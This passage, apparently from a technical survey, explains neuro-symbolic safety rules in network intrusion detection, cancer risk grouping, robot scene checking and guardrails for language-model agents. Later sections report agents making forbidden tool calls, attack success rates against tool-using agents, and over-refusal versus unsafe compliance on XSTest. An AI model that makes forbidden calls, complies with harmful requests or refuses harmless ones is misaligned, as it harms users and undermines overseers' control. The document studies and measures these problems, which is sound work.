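With 50 labels on packets, Anchored raises macro-F1 from 0.632 to 0.977 and almost eliminates false positives. But on the combined data with 5,000 labels, it does much worse than the network alone and flags nearly 10% of benign traffic. The rules alone flag 7.7% there, so their false alarms seem to carry over to Anchored. With that many labels, the network was good enough to filter them out, but Anchored doesn't let it overrule a sufficient rule.

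In Safety Net, letting either the rule or the network raise an alert increases the false-positive rate from 0.013 to 0.061 on flows with 5,000 labels. About 20% of the test flows are attacks, so even at the higher rate, a system that caught every attack would be right in about 80% of its alerts. If only one flow in 1,000 were an attack, the same system would be right in 1.6% of its alerts, compared with about 7% at the lower rate. Analysts who have to check 60 false alarms for each real attack may stop checking.

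Saad and colleagues retrained the network and the strengths of the rules under each policy, so these numbers don't measure the effect of adding rules to a finished network. One sign of the retraining is that Safety Net has fewer false positives on packets than the network alone (0.030 compared with 0.075). Adding alerts to a fixed network could not reduce its false positives.

The comparison at 50 labels is also less fair than it looks, because the network alone had 50 examples of each attack while the rules came from a larger pool of historical traffic. Saad and colleagues acknowledge this. They also report that three of the policies did better on packets with 50 labels than the network alone did with 10,000. They describe this as a 200-fold reduction in required training data, but that is true only for someone who already has the rules.

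Simpler methods can be as accurate as DeepWeave when there are many labels. On packets with 5,000 labels, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, scored 0.995, higher than every DeepWeave policy. On flows with 10,000 labels, another method based on decision trees scored 0.936, while the policies that require the rules and the network to agree scored about 0.925. Neither tree-based method guarantees how particular cases will be classified, but with enough labeled examples, most of the accuracy that DeepWeave adds at 50 labels can be achieved without rules.

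### How many attacks still get through

Macro-F1 is a poor measure of missed attacks, because a system can raise its score a lot without missing fewer of them. On packets, most of the systems already detected nearly all attacks, and Saad and colleagues attribute most of the difference in macro-F1 to false positives and to confusion between kinds of attack.

Recall for each class is more informative. For the Guarded policy on flows with 50 labels, it was:

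| Kind of traffic | Recall |
|---|---|
| Password guessing by brute force | 0.985 |
| Port scans (probing for open services) | 0.981 |
| Denial of service | 0.964 |
| Attacks on web applications | 0.877 |
| Bots (machines under an attacker's control) | 0.796 |

The weakest results are for the two rarest attacks, even though this was one of the best policies on flows, with a macro-F1 of 0.849. Judging by the number and precision of the alerts, the test contained only about 113 flows from bots, and the system failed to identify 23 of them, about a fifth. Some of the 23 may have received another attack label and still caused an alert.

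Saad and colleagues also simulated attackers who disguise their traffic by delaying packets, padding them or adding dummy ones. Disguised port scans got past the rules alone in 3.6% of attempts and past the network alone in 72.5%. Under Hard Gate, where getting past either component is enough, 75.8% succeeded. Under Safety Net, an attacker should have to get past both, yet 48.8% succeeded. With the same rules and plain yes-or-no logic, the figure should not have been much above 3.6%. It was probably higher because Safety Net combines probabilities and training had changed the rules' strengths, so a confident prediction from the network could outweigh a rule that applied.

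### Where the rules come from

The choice of rules can matter more than the choice of policy. In a further test, Saad and colleagues kept the Guarded policy and replaced the rules with new sets from different sources, using 500 labels per attack class:

| Source of the rules | Macro-F1 | Attacks detected | Benign traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 0.841 | 96.5% | 1.16% |
| Generated from traffic data | 0.430 | 51.7% | 0.06% |
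| Derived from expert descriptions of attacks | 0.440 | 70.2% | 0.21% |
| Proposed by OpenAI's Codex | 0.767 | 76.9% | 0.78% |
| Proposed by Anthropic's Claude | 0.703 | 61.8% | 0.60% |

Each new set had only one training run, and the program that selected the rules had to keep false alarms below 1%, so the exact ranking may not mean much, but the results vary enormously. Under Guarded, the network can't raise an alert unless a rule supports it, so the detector misses any attack the rules don't cover. With an override, the network still decides when no rule covers an attack, but nothing stops the false alarms from a bad rule.

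DeepWeave's tests for new rules would also reject many rules that someone might want for critical cases. The rule in the 10,000-case example has a precision of 40%, far below the 90% required of a sufficient rule, and it finds only 20% of all unsafe cases, so it fails as a helper too. Requiring 90% precision makes sense for a detector that must not give its analysts too many false alarms. But as a break-even threshold, 90% would mean that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, while NICE's threshold of 3% means that a miss is at least 32 times as bad as a false alarm. No program that learns rules from examples would have found the asthma rule in the Pittsburgh records.

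DeepWeave can also use rules written by experts. For a critical case, engineers could write a rule with yes-or-no conditions and apply it after the system has chosen its label, so that neither the training nor a disqualifier can weaken it.

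## Recognising the critical case

Before a rule can overrule a network, the system must determine whether the rule's conditions hold. This is easy for the ACAS Xu rules, because they compare measured distances, angles and speeds with fixed numbers. The measurements may be slightly off, but engineers can allow for this by slightly widening the range of values that triggers the rule.

A neural network has to infer many conditions from images, text or other raw data because no sensor measures them directly. Examples include a pedestrian stepping into the road and a robot holding scissors close to someone. The rule uses this second network's output, so the override's guarantee covers only the cases in which the network recognises the condition.

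### Symbol correctness

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, give this problem a precise form. They divide a system into three parts. A neural network $f$ turns the raw input into scores, a function $g$ turns the scores into symbols (definite statements such as "this digit is a 3"), and a program $p$ applies the rules to the symbols. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the true symbols for input $x$ and $o(x)$ the correct final output. Then the system is

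$$\text{symbol correct at } x \text{ if } g(f(x)) = \alpha(x), \qquad \text{output correct at } x \text{ if } p(g(f(x))) = o(x)$$

If the program is right, symbol correctness implies output correctness. The reverse doesn't hold, because the network described earlier that classifies a 3 and a 5 as two 4s gets the right sum from two wrong symbols.

A proof about the rules also depends on symbol correctness to guarantee anything about the actual input. For example, the sum of two digits is provably at least as large as either digit, but the proof covers only the digits the network recognised. If the network misclassifies a handwritten 9 as a 4 and the rules add 1, the output is 5, which is smaller than the 9 on the page.

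The same applies to an override. With $T(x)$ for the trigger as computed and $T^{*}(x)$ for whether the condition is really present, the override guarantees the first of these statements, while people want the second:

$$T(x) \Rightarrow \text{unsafe} \qquad\qquad T^{*}(x) \Rightarrow \text{unsafe}$$

The second follows from the first if $T$ is true whenever $T^{*}$ is. This is a weaker requirement than full symbol correctness, because the detector may report the condition when it is absent, as long as it never misses a case where the condition is present. Engineers can therefore make the detector oversensitive and accept more false alarms.

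### How many critical cases still get through

Suppose the trigger detector finds 95% of critical cases, and the main network alone misses 15% of them. A critical case gets through only if the detector overlooks it and the network also labels it safe:

$$\text{combined miss rate} = 0.05 \times P(\text{network misses} \mid \text{detector overlooks})$$

If the two kinds of failure are independent, the network misses 15% of the cases that the detector overlooks, and the combined miss rate is 0.75%. If the network misses every case that the detector overlooks, the combined rate is 5%. Out of 10,000 critical cases, the network alone would miss 1,500. With the rule, the system would miss between 75 and 500 if the failures are independent or tend to coincide.

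Assuming that the two networks fail independently is optimistic when both use the same image, since a pedestrian in dark clothes at night is hard for either to detect. If the other network misses 60% of the cases that the detector overlooks, the combined miss rate is 3%, four times the rate for independent failures. This share is also hard to measure, because 1,000 critical test cases include only about 50 that the detector overlooks.

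The 5% ceiling holds regardless of how the failures are related. Lowering the detector's threshold until it finds 99% of critical cases reduces the ceiling to 1% but causes more false triggers.

### Cancer rules with priorities

*EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) reports separately how often a system detected its triggers and how often it then followed its rules. EndoGov sorts patients with endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb, into four risk groups: low, intermediate, high-intermediate and high. The group helps doctors decide whether a patient needs radiotherapy or chemotherapy after surgery.

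Doctors traditionally judge the risk by how far the tumour has spread and how its cells look under a microscope. But patients whose tumours have certain mutations in the POLE gene have an excellent outlook even when the cells look aggressive, so guidelines count these tumours as low risk at an early stage. Only 5% to 15% of these cancers have such a mutation, so a network trained for average accuracy can learn to rely on how the cells look and misclassify this small group.

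Three components of EndoGov, which Dai and colleagues call agents, first describe the patient. One compares images of the tissue with typical examples of six tumour types, another determines the tumour's molecular type, and the third organises the stage and other clinical data. A fourth component then applies 12 rules. Each rule has a priority number, and if several rules apply, the one with the lowest number decides. These seven are strict:

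| Priority | Condition | Risk group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | POLE mutation | Low |
| 2 | Abnormal p53 (a protein that normally suppresses tumours) | High |
| 2 | Abnormal p53, but stage IA and no growth into the muscle of the womb | High-intermediate |
| 3 | Faulty repair of DNA copying errors, stage II or later | High-intermediate |
| 4 | Stage III or later | High |
| 4 | Certain aggressive cell types | High |
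| 4 | Stage IVB | High |

The second rule about p53 is an explicit exception to the first. If no strict rule applies, EndoGov uses five more rules based on a guideline's risk table, and a language model decides the unclear cases. The language model cannot change the result of a strict rule.

These rules can conflict, unlike rules that can only require "unsafe". A tumour with both a POLE mutation and abnormal p53 would be low risk by one rule and high risk by another. The priorities settle this in favour of low risk. Concin, Matias-Guiu and colleagues (2021) recommend the same in *ESGO/ESTRO/ESP guidelines for the management of patients with endometrial carcinoma*.

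### Following the rules and still missing patients

On 541 patients from a public collection of tumour data, EndoGov chose the correct risk group 94.3% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the best purely neural system. The correct group here is the one that follows from the guidelines, whatever later happened to the patient. Dai and colleagues also examined the patients whose tumours had a POLE mutation or abnormal p53:

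| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did EndoGov detect the mutation or abnormal p53? | Yes for 201 of 212 patients (94.8%) |
| Did it follow the rule once it had detected a trigger? | Yes for all but two of 224 patients |
| Did the patient end up in the right group? | Yes for 207 of 212 patients |

Dai and colleagues give the rule-violation rate in the second row as 0.93%, although two out of 224 is 0.89%. In both violations, the program applied the exception for early tumours with abnormal p53 to a patient who did not qualify. The end-to-end violation rate of 2.4% in the last row leaves out those two patients, who were among 12 borderline cases that the researchers excluded from this part of the study.

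All five errors in the last row began with a missed detection. EndoGov missed 11 triggers. Its other rules still put six of those patients in the right group but misclassified the other five (45%), compared with 8.4% of all the patients they handled. Eleven patients are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference suggests that the failures were not independent.

A simpler system was enough to comply with the rules. When Dai and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to choose the risk group directly, its answers broke the strict rules for 17.3% of the patients those rules covered. A plain override, which applies the rules to the model's answers afterwards, reduced this to zero. But overall accuracy was still only 52.9%, because the override doesn't change the answers for patients without a trigger. Dai and colleagues also object that a plain override doesn't record whether the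 system detected the trigger or what evidence it used.

EndoGov determines the molecular type either from direct test results or by inferring it from RNA, which reflects how active each gene is. Its accuracy was 98.6% for the 365 patients with direct test results and 85.2% for the other 176, whose type it had to infer. Dai and colleagues attribute this drop of 13.4 percentage points to relying on RNA.

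However, the two groups contain different kinds of patients. By the paper's counts, none of the 176 patients in the RNA group had any of the three molecular abnormalities in the rules. Their risk depends on a combination of other findings, which makes them the hardest to classify. Because the RNA group contained no trigger mutations, the 13.4 points don't measure how often RNA inference misses one.

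On 95 patients from another collection, EndoGov's overall accuracy was 84.2%, and it was right for all 17 patients to whom it applied a strict rule. Yet it put 14 of the 27 high-risk patients, more than half, in too low a group. All 15 of its errors involved tumours with abnormal p53 that it had classified as having no special molecular type. Purely neural systems had overall accuracies of only 21% to 31%, but Dai and colleagues had not adapted them to the new data.

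Dai and colleagues also simulated a cautious policy that accepts the system's answer only when a strict rule applies and sends everyone else to a doctor. On the second collection, this would have caught all 15 errors, but doctors would have had to review 82% of patients.

### A top-priority rule that lowers the risk

The asthma override can only raise the assigned risk, so a false trigger takes up a hospital bed unnecessarily. EndoGov's top-priority rule lowers the risk, so if the system wrongly detects a POLE mutation in a dangerous tumour, the patient may not get the treatment they need. An oversensitive detector would make this system miss dangerous tumours instead of raising false alarms. Concin and colleagues count a tumour as POLE-mutated only if it has a disease-causing variant in one particular part of the gene. In the first collection, EndoGov produced 12 false triggers, one of them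 for POLE. All 12 patients still ended up in the right group, but Dai and colleagues warn against relying on this coincidence.

The rule can also do harm when the detection is right. As printed in the paper, it has no condition about the stage and outranks the rules for advanced tumours. A POLE-mutated tumour that has spread to distant organs (stage IVB) would therefore count as low risk. Dai and colleagues cite the guideline of Concin and colleagues and one by Oaknin, Bosse and colleagues (2022), in *Endometrial cancer*, but neither supports this:

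| Stage of a POLE-mutated tumour | Dai and colleagues | Oaknin and colleagues | Concin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| I or II | Low | Low | Low, if surgery removed the whole tumour |
| III | Low | Possibly low, but no data on the safety of omitting further treatment | Not enough data to assign a group |
| IVB | Low | Outside the risk table | Metastatic |

For stage III, the table by Oaknin and colleagues is inconsistent, since another row assigns high risk to all stage III tumours that surgeons have completely removed, regardless of molecular type. The PORTEC-3 trial provides some evidence for a lower risk, since patients with POLE mutations survived very well even when their tumours were advanced. But every patient in the trial received at least radiotherapy, so it can't show whether omitting treatment is safe.

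POLE mutations are uncommon in advanced cancer, so the error may affect few patients and could easily go undetected in a test on 541 people. A simple correction would be to add "stage I or II" to the trigger and let doctors decide about later stages.

Two other printed rules differ from the guidelines. Both guidelines assign intermediate risk to the early p53 tumours in the exception, while EndoGov assigns high-intermediate risk, which at least errs on the side of caution. The rule about faulty DNA repair is more worrying. It outranks the stage III rule, so under the printed rules a stage III tumour with this fault would be rated high-intermediate, although both guidelines rate it high risk if surgery has removed all of it. But this rule doesn't appear in the paper's count of the strict rules that decided cases, so the program may not match the printed table.

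Each of these rules looks plausible on its own, and the problem appears only when someone works out which rule takes precedence for a particular patient. One researcher translated the guidelines into rules and a second checked them. Dai and colleagues plan a review by three cancer specialists. The rules will also need updating as the guidelines change. EndoGov uses the 2021 edition from Concin and colleagues, although a newer one, *ESGO guidelines 2025* (2025), had already appeared.

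### Right decisions with the wrong symbols

EndoGov's detection errors at least led to wrong answers that a test could reveal. A reasoning shortcut can go unnoticed, because the network's symbols are wrong but its final answers are right. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its only feedback is whether it should have stopped, it may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, because both lead to the same decision. The mistake becomes dangerous when developers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians:

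| Scene | What the network reports | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, no pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Drives on, correctly |
| Green light, pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Drives on, wrongly |

Testing the ordinary car's decisions would never reveal the shortcut. Confusing two triggers is harmless while both lead to the same label, but it matters once someone changes the rule, gives the triggers different priorities or relies on the system's explanation for its decision.

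Bembenek and Murray show that correct final answers can't rule out shortcuts in general. In their example, a program receives two handwritten bits and outputs 1 if they differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every output right. More training data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the correct and swapped readings produce identical outputs. The argument assumes that the network gets no other information about the symbols, so it doesn't apply if developers first train the network on labelled digits.

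Some rules leave much less room for shortcuts. For example, when a network learns to add two digits, a total of 0 means that both digits are 0. Once the network recognises zeros reliably, the total of any pair containing a zero gives the other digit. The risk of shortcuts therefore depends on both the rule and the training examples.

### Labelling the concepts directly

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols as well as the final decision. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light" and label them in the training data. The network then predicts these concepts before it makes its decision. In the example with two bits, a single labelled 0 would expose the swapped reading.

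Marra and colleagues note that this requires a suitable list of concepts and usually a label for each one, which is expensive. Some newer versions name the concepts automatically using pretrained vision-language models, which process both images and text. This reduces human labelling but may introduce those models' errors. Users can also correct individual concepts while the system is in use, if they understand what the concepts mean.

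Labelled concepts define what a symbol should mean, but the network can still fail to recognise the concept. EndoGov's tissue component, which works with labelled examples, identified the right tumour type 82% of the time and had it among its three best matches 94% of the time. It mostly confused two neighbouring grades of tumour, on which human experts also disagree. Measuring these error rates requires concept labels, and engineers need such rates to calculate how many critical cases the system will miss.

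### Learning predicates from rule labels

In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid labelling every predicate. Experts supply the rules for their system, NEUPRO, which learns the predicates from photographs labelled only with whether the scene satisfies each relevant rule.

A pretrained detector first finds the objects in the photograph. A small network then gives each predicate a value between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 for "the robot is holding scissors" and 0.8 for "the scissors are close to a person". NEUPRO multiplies the values of conditions joined by "and", so a rule that requires both has a value of 0.72. If several combinations of objects could satisfy the same rule, it combines their values with a smooth version of the maximum:

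$$\text{softor}_{\gamma}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \gamma \log \sum_{i} e^{x_i/\gamma}$$

where a small $\gamma$ brings the result close to the largest value. All these steps are differentiable, so training can work backwards from an error in the rule's value to the predicates. If the scene is in fact unsafe, training raises both 0.9 and 0.8. If it is safe, at least one of the two is too high, but the label doesn't reveal which. Other photographs have to settle that, for example one in which the robot holds scissors far from anyone.

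Ye and colleagues tested NEUPRO on seven tasks with photographs of real robots. It classified 92% to 100% of the scenes correctly in each task, and 92% when all the tasks were combined. Two small vision-language models reached at most 55% on the combined tasks, even when their instructions included the rules. Larger models would probably do better. Ordinary classifiers, trained separately for each task, scored 79% to 98%.

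One test used scenes with the same arrangement of objects but different consequences, since holding a hard object above a laptop is unsafe and holding a soft one there is safe. NEUPRO classified every scene correctly. Without the rules in its instructions, the model Qwen3.5 called nearly every scene safe, so it classified 96% of the soft-object scenes correctly and none of the hard-object scenes.

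NEUPRO's predicates also remained accurate for new objects and in new tasks. This is some evidence against shortcuts, because a predicate with the wrong meaning would probably fail when another rule used it. But the direct test used only five photographs per predicate. If the photographs count as independent tests, five correct answers out of five rule out only error rates above about 45%.

NEUPRO also has no information about objects its detector misses. If the detector misses the scissors, the rule about scissors can't apply, however well the network has learned what "close to a person" means.

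### Filtering out inconsistent evidence

Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, tackle unreliable symbols at an earlier point, when a program learns the rules themselves. Their system learns when two aircraft on or near a runway are in danger of colliding. A language model extracts facts from accident and incident reports, and a vision-language model extracts facts from images of normal airport traffic. Both models make mistakes, so World2Rules filters the results in four steps:

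1. It checks that the extracted facts are well formed and make sense, and discards a report after three failed attempts.
2. It pairs each report with a normal scene and looks for rules that flag the incident but not the normal scene. If it finds none, it discards the pair.
3. It adds the remaining pairs one at a time. It keeps a new pair only if some set of rules is still right about every example so far, and otherwise removes some or all of the new examples.
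4. It deletes any rule that explains less than 20% as many incidents as the rule that explains the most.

From 300 reports, World2Rules learned 15 readable rules. One of them flags a danger when an aircraft is landing on a runway that another aircraft is crossing. Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 44 dangerous and 44 safe examples:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Language model writes the rules | 70.4% |
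| Rule learner without steps 2 and 3 | 50.8% |
| World2Rules | 94.0% |

World2Rules raised no false alarms and detected 88.6% of the dangerous examples, so it missed five of the 44. With only 10 reports to learn from, it missed 28.

The filtering helps, but it can lose rare critical cases. Step 3 treats accepted examples as more reliable than new ones, so it may discard an accurate report of an unusual accident that doesn't fit them. Step 4 can delete a correct rule because few accidents of the kind it covers have happened. Wang and colleagues prove that before step 4 the rules are right about every example the system kept. After step 4 the rules still raise no false alarms on those examples, but they may miss some of the accidents among them. Where missed accidents are more dangerous than false alarms, a person should review the discarded reports and rules.

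Consistency also doesn't prove the facts are true. If the language model misread the same phrase the same way in every report, the resulting facts could agree with each other and pass every step.

The test also did not measure how well a system recognises these situations in operation, because Wang and colleagues wrote the facts for the test examples by hand. At a real airport, another system would first have to recognise that one aircraft is landing and another is still on the runway.

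## Rules in safety filters for language models

A safety filter for a language model, often called a guardrail, judges a user's request, the model's reply or the model's next action. The ACAS Xu rules can define "directly ahead" in feet and radians, but there is no unit for how dangerous a sentence is. Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, wrote pairs of sentences that look alike but differ in meaning. For example, a person who "kills two birds with one stone" by listening to lectures while jogging is doing something harmless, but a person who kills a bird with a stone for fun is not. A rule triggered by the words "kill", "bird" and "stone" would flag both.

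Researchers often leave "unsafe" undefined too. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks (standard tests) for the safety and security of agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a booking system. Of these, 49 state no requirements, and 19 give only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". In one benchmark, no sensible rule could satisfy the requirements, because an agent had to refuse a question about whether a sales lead was qualified but answer a nearly identical question elsewhere.

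*SafePyramid* (2026) reports that ten leading language models and five specialised filters were far from reliable at applying a written policy, especially when one rule depended on another.

How a rule can be applied depends on where the harm would occur. If an agent tries to cancel a plane ticket, a program can look up the ticket and apply an exact check. If the harm is in the words themselves, a neural network has to interpret them before any rule can apply, and designers often write rules that use the network's probabilities.

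### Exact checks on an agent's actions

Hong and colleagues also examined how many safety and security requirements a program could enforce exactly. They chose three benchmarks for agents with narrow tasks. For τ²-Bench (customer service) and CAR-bench (a voice assistant in a car), they went through the written policies sentence by sentence. The third, MedAgentBench (medical records), had no such policy, so they had GPT-5.2 write 50 requirements and took another 38 from an automated analysis of possible hazards. They then removed sentences that were not requirements on the agent or that made no sense with its tools:

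| Benchmark | Requirements | Exactly enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The 74% is a rough guide, since nearly half of the requirements come from a medical policy that no doctor wrote.

Ordinary programming covers 88 of the 93 requirements. Before a cancellation, for example, the program checks that the ticket belongs to the customer. It can also reject malformed tool calls, ask the customer to confirm through a fixed dialog, or show a fixed summary instead of the model's own words. The other five requirements need either a way to track where information goes or a record of the order of events, for example to block every tool until the customer has logged in.

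Four kinds of requirements are hard to check exactly. Some concern tone, such as staying neutral. Others forbid the agent to make things up, or set the order of its questions. The rest need common sense. For example, an airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and checking this requires judging what counts as asking.

Engineers can sometimes replace an inexact requirement with an exact one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this rule perfectly, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

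### The effect on task success

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the exact checks. The agents had the full policy in their instructions either way:

| Agent | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
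| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, the program rejects every call that would break these rules, so no run can break them. This guarantee does not extend to requirements without a check, and for the medical agent the researchers implemented only 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements.

The improvement in task success is more surprising. It is statistically significant for the car assistant and the medical agent, but not for the airline agents, which had only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that task success improves because a failed call returns an error message explaining why it failed, so the agent can try a permitted action instead of finishing with a wrong result.

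A newer experiment partly supports this explanation. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and medium-sized Qwen models on τ²-Bench. Without checks, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. When the checks blocked forbidden calls without giving a reason, this fell to 68.9%. When the agent also learned which rule it had broken and received a hint, it was 70.9%, not significantly different from the rate without checks. So explanations seem to help, but the checks did not improve overall task success in this experiment.

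### A gate that blocks by default

LeanGuard allows a tool call under these conditions:

$$\text{allow} \iff (\text{some permit holds}) \wedge (\text{all requirements hold}) \wedge (\text{no prohibition holds}) \wedge (\text{no errors})$$

LeanGuard blocks a call when a fact that a rule needs is missing, whereas an override does nothing if the fact that would trigger it is missing from the record. The facts come from the company's database and a log of earlier events, so an agent's claim that the customer agreed does not satisfy a rule. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar gate that ignores the model's claims and decides within microseconds, without calling a language model.

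Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved that the program allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. Without the program, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, compared with none when it was in place.

The proof assumes that the database is accurate, that every important call passes through the gate and that the rules are right. It does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of the customer's consent, so even an exact rule about consent is only as reliable as that record. In the experiments, a language model simulated the customer's confirmation, and an audit found that it sometimes did so incorrectly.

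Blocking by default can also make an agent nearly useless. In another test, agents were allowed to read data but not change it. The success rate of attacks that directly instructed them to misuse their tools fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, success on those tasks stayed at about 75% while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

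Someone still has to turn the written policy into rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a language model do this for MedAgentBench, and the resulting rules covered much more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that such translations usually come from a model whose output nobody validates. A program that applies a mistranslated rule will make the same mistake every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026) therefore recommends testing the rules on scenarios written by other people.

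Checks on tool calls cannot stop harm in the reply itself. In customer service and travel, attacks aimed at producing a harmful reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. Preventing these attacks requires a filter that interprets text.

### Probabilistic logic

A network that reads text can rarely determine with certainty whether a predicate such as "the user is asking for help with fraud" is true. Probabilistic logic lets rules account for this uncertainty. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (2013) defines a probabilistic logic program as a logic program in which some facts have probabilities.

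ProbLog is a language for writing such programs. KU Leuven's tutorial *Tossing coins* introduces it with two coins that land on heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. A rule that requires both heads holds with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, and one that requires at least one head holds with probability $1 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8$.

Here is a tiny safety filter in the same language, with made-up probabilities:

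```
0.5::weapons_request.
0.4::fraud_request.
0.8::gives_instructions.

unsafe :- weapons_request, gives_instructions.
unsafe :- fraud_request, gives_instructions.
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The rule about weapons has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$, and the rule about fraud $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. We can't combine these two numbers as we did with the coins, because both rules depend on the same fact, that the reply gives instructions. ProbLog instead adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts in which at least one rule applies:

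| Weapons request | Fraud request | Gives instructions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 |

The reply is therefore unsafe with a probability of 0.56. The rules are strict, and only the facts are uncertain. The calculation treats the three facts as independent, which may not be true when one network estimates all of them from the same text.

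### PL-Guard

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, use ProbLog to check a language model's replies. Their main policy has 16 predicates, some about the user's request and some about the reply. The system works in four steps:

1. The language model drafts a reply.
2. For each predicate, a language model reads the request and the draft and answers "True" or "False". PL-Guard does not use the answer itself, but the probabilities $q^T$ and $q^F$ that the model gives to the two words. The predicate's probability is $q^T/(q^T + q^F)$.
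3. ProbLog calculates the probability of each rule. If any rule about unsafe replies exceeds 0.5, PL-Guard recommends refusing or rewriting. If only a rule about unnecessary refusals does, it recommends answering helpfully. Otherwise the draft can stay.
4. The language model writes the final reply, with the recommendation and the rule probabilities in its instructions.

PL-Guard uses the probability of the strongest single rule, not the combined probability. In the example above, the strongest rule reaches only 0.40, so PL-Guard would not intervene, although the combined probability is 0.56. Chatterji and colleagues chose the single-rule probability because several weakly supported rules can produce a high combined probability. The main policy has eight rules about unsafe replies, and if each had an independent probability of 0.1, the combined probability would be 0.57.

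Multiplying probabilities also makes rules with several conditions harder to trigger. If the network assigns a probability of 0.7 both to the request being harmful and to the reply giving instructions, the product is only 0.49. PL-Guard would then leave the reply unchanged, even though each condition is more likely than not.

### Unsafe compliance and over-refusal

Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. A miss here is unsafe compliance, meaning that the model gives harmful help. A false alarm is over-refusal, meaning that it refuses a harmless request or limits its answer unnecessarily. All four methods used the same language model, Phi-3:

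| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 22.0% (44 of 200) | 2.0% (5 of 250) |
| Policy added to the instructions | 0.0% (0) | 33.2% (83) |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% (12) | 5.2% (13) |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% (1) | 14.4% (36) |

PL-Guard prevents 11 more harmful replies than the judge but adds 23 unnecessary refusals. It is therefore the better choice on this test if a harmful reply is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary refusal, and most people would probably agree that it is.

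Real traffic contains far fewer unsafe requests. If they made up one in 1,000 and the rates stayed the same, PL-Guard would cause nearly 1,700 extra refusals for each harmful reply it prevented. The true number would probably be much lower, since most everyday requests don't sound dangerous, but XSTest can't show how much lower.

The percentages also depend on how the replies are judged. The table uses the judgments of another language model, Qwen3.5. A simple program that searches for typical refusal phrases put PL-Guard's over-refusal at 34.0%, but Chatterji and colleagues consider this method unreliable because it also counts answers with caveats as refusals. The sample size adds uncertainty, since one harmful reply in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8%.

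More detailed rules helped up to a point. With only four predicates, unsafe compliance was 2.0% and over-refusal was 16.4%. Increasing the number of predicates from 16 to 24 changed neither rate.

PL-Guard's main advantage over the judge may be that people can trace its decisions. For example, when a user asked how to blow up a balloon, the draft reply refused. The network assigned a probability of 0.867 to "the reply refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". Their product is about 0.54, just above the threshold, so PL-Guard correctly recommended answering.

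Another user asked for someone else's official record, which XSTest labels unsafe. The network gave "harmful request" a probability of 0.060 and "harmful reply" 0.107, so the rule's probability was only 0.006 and PL-Guard kept the draft. The final reply directed the user to the relevant government office. ProbLog's calculation was correct, but the predicates did not capture the privacy risk. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding predicates for other people's records and for whether the user is authorised to see them. They note that XSTest's label is debatable, because pointing someone to an official channel is arguably safe.

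### Weighted rules in R²-Guard

In PL-Guard, a rule always applies when its conditions are true. Kang and Li's earlier system, R²-Guard, also gives the rules themselves weights. Networks first estimate the probability of each category, such as "fraud", and of the overall label "unsafe". Rules then connect them, for example "fraud implies unsafe". For every combination $\mu$ of true and false labels, the system calculates

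$$F(\mu) = \prod_i p_i^{\mu_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\mu_i} \;\cdot\; \exp\Big(\sum_{j:\,\mu \text{ satisfies rule } j} w_j\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the network's probability for label $i$, $\mu_i$ is 1 if the label is true and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of rule $j$. The probability of "unsafe" is the sum of $F$ over the combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the sum over all combinations. In Kang and Li's example, this raised the probability from 0.48 to 0.63, enough to flag the text at a threshold of 0.5.

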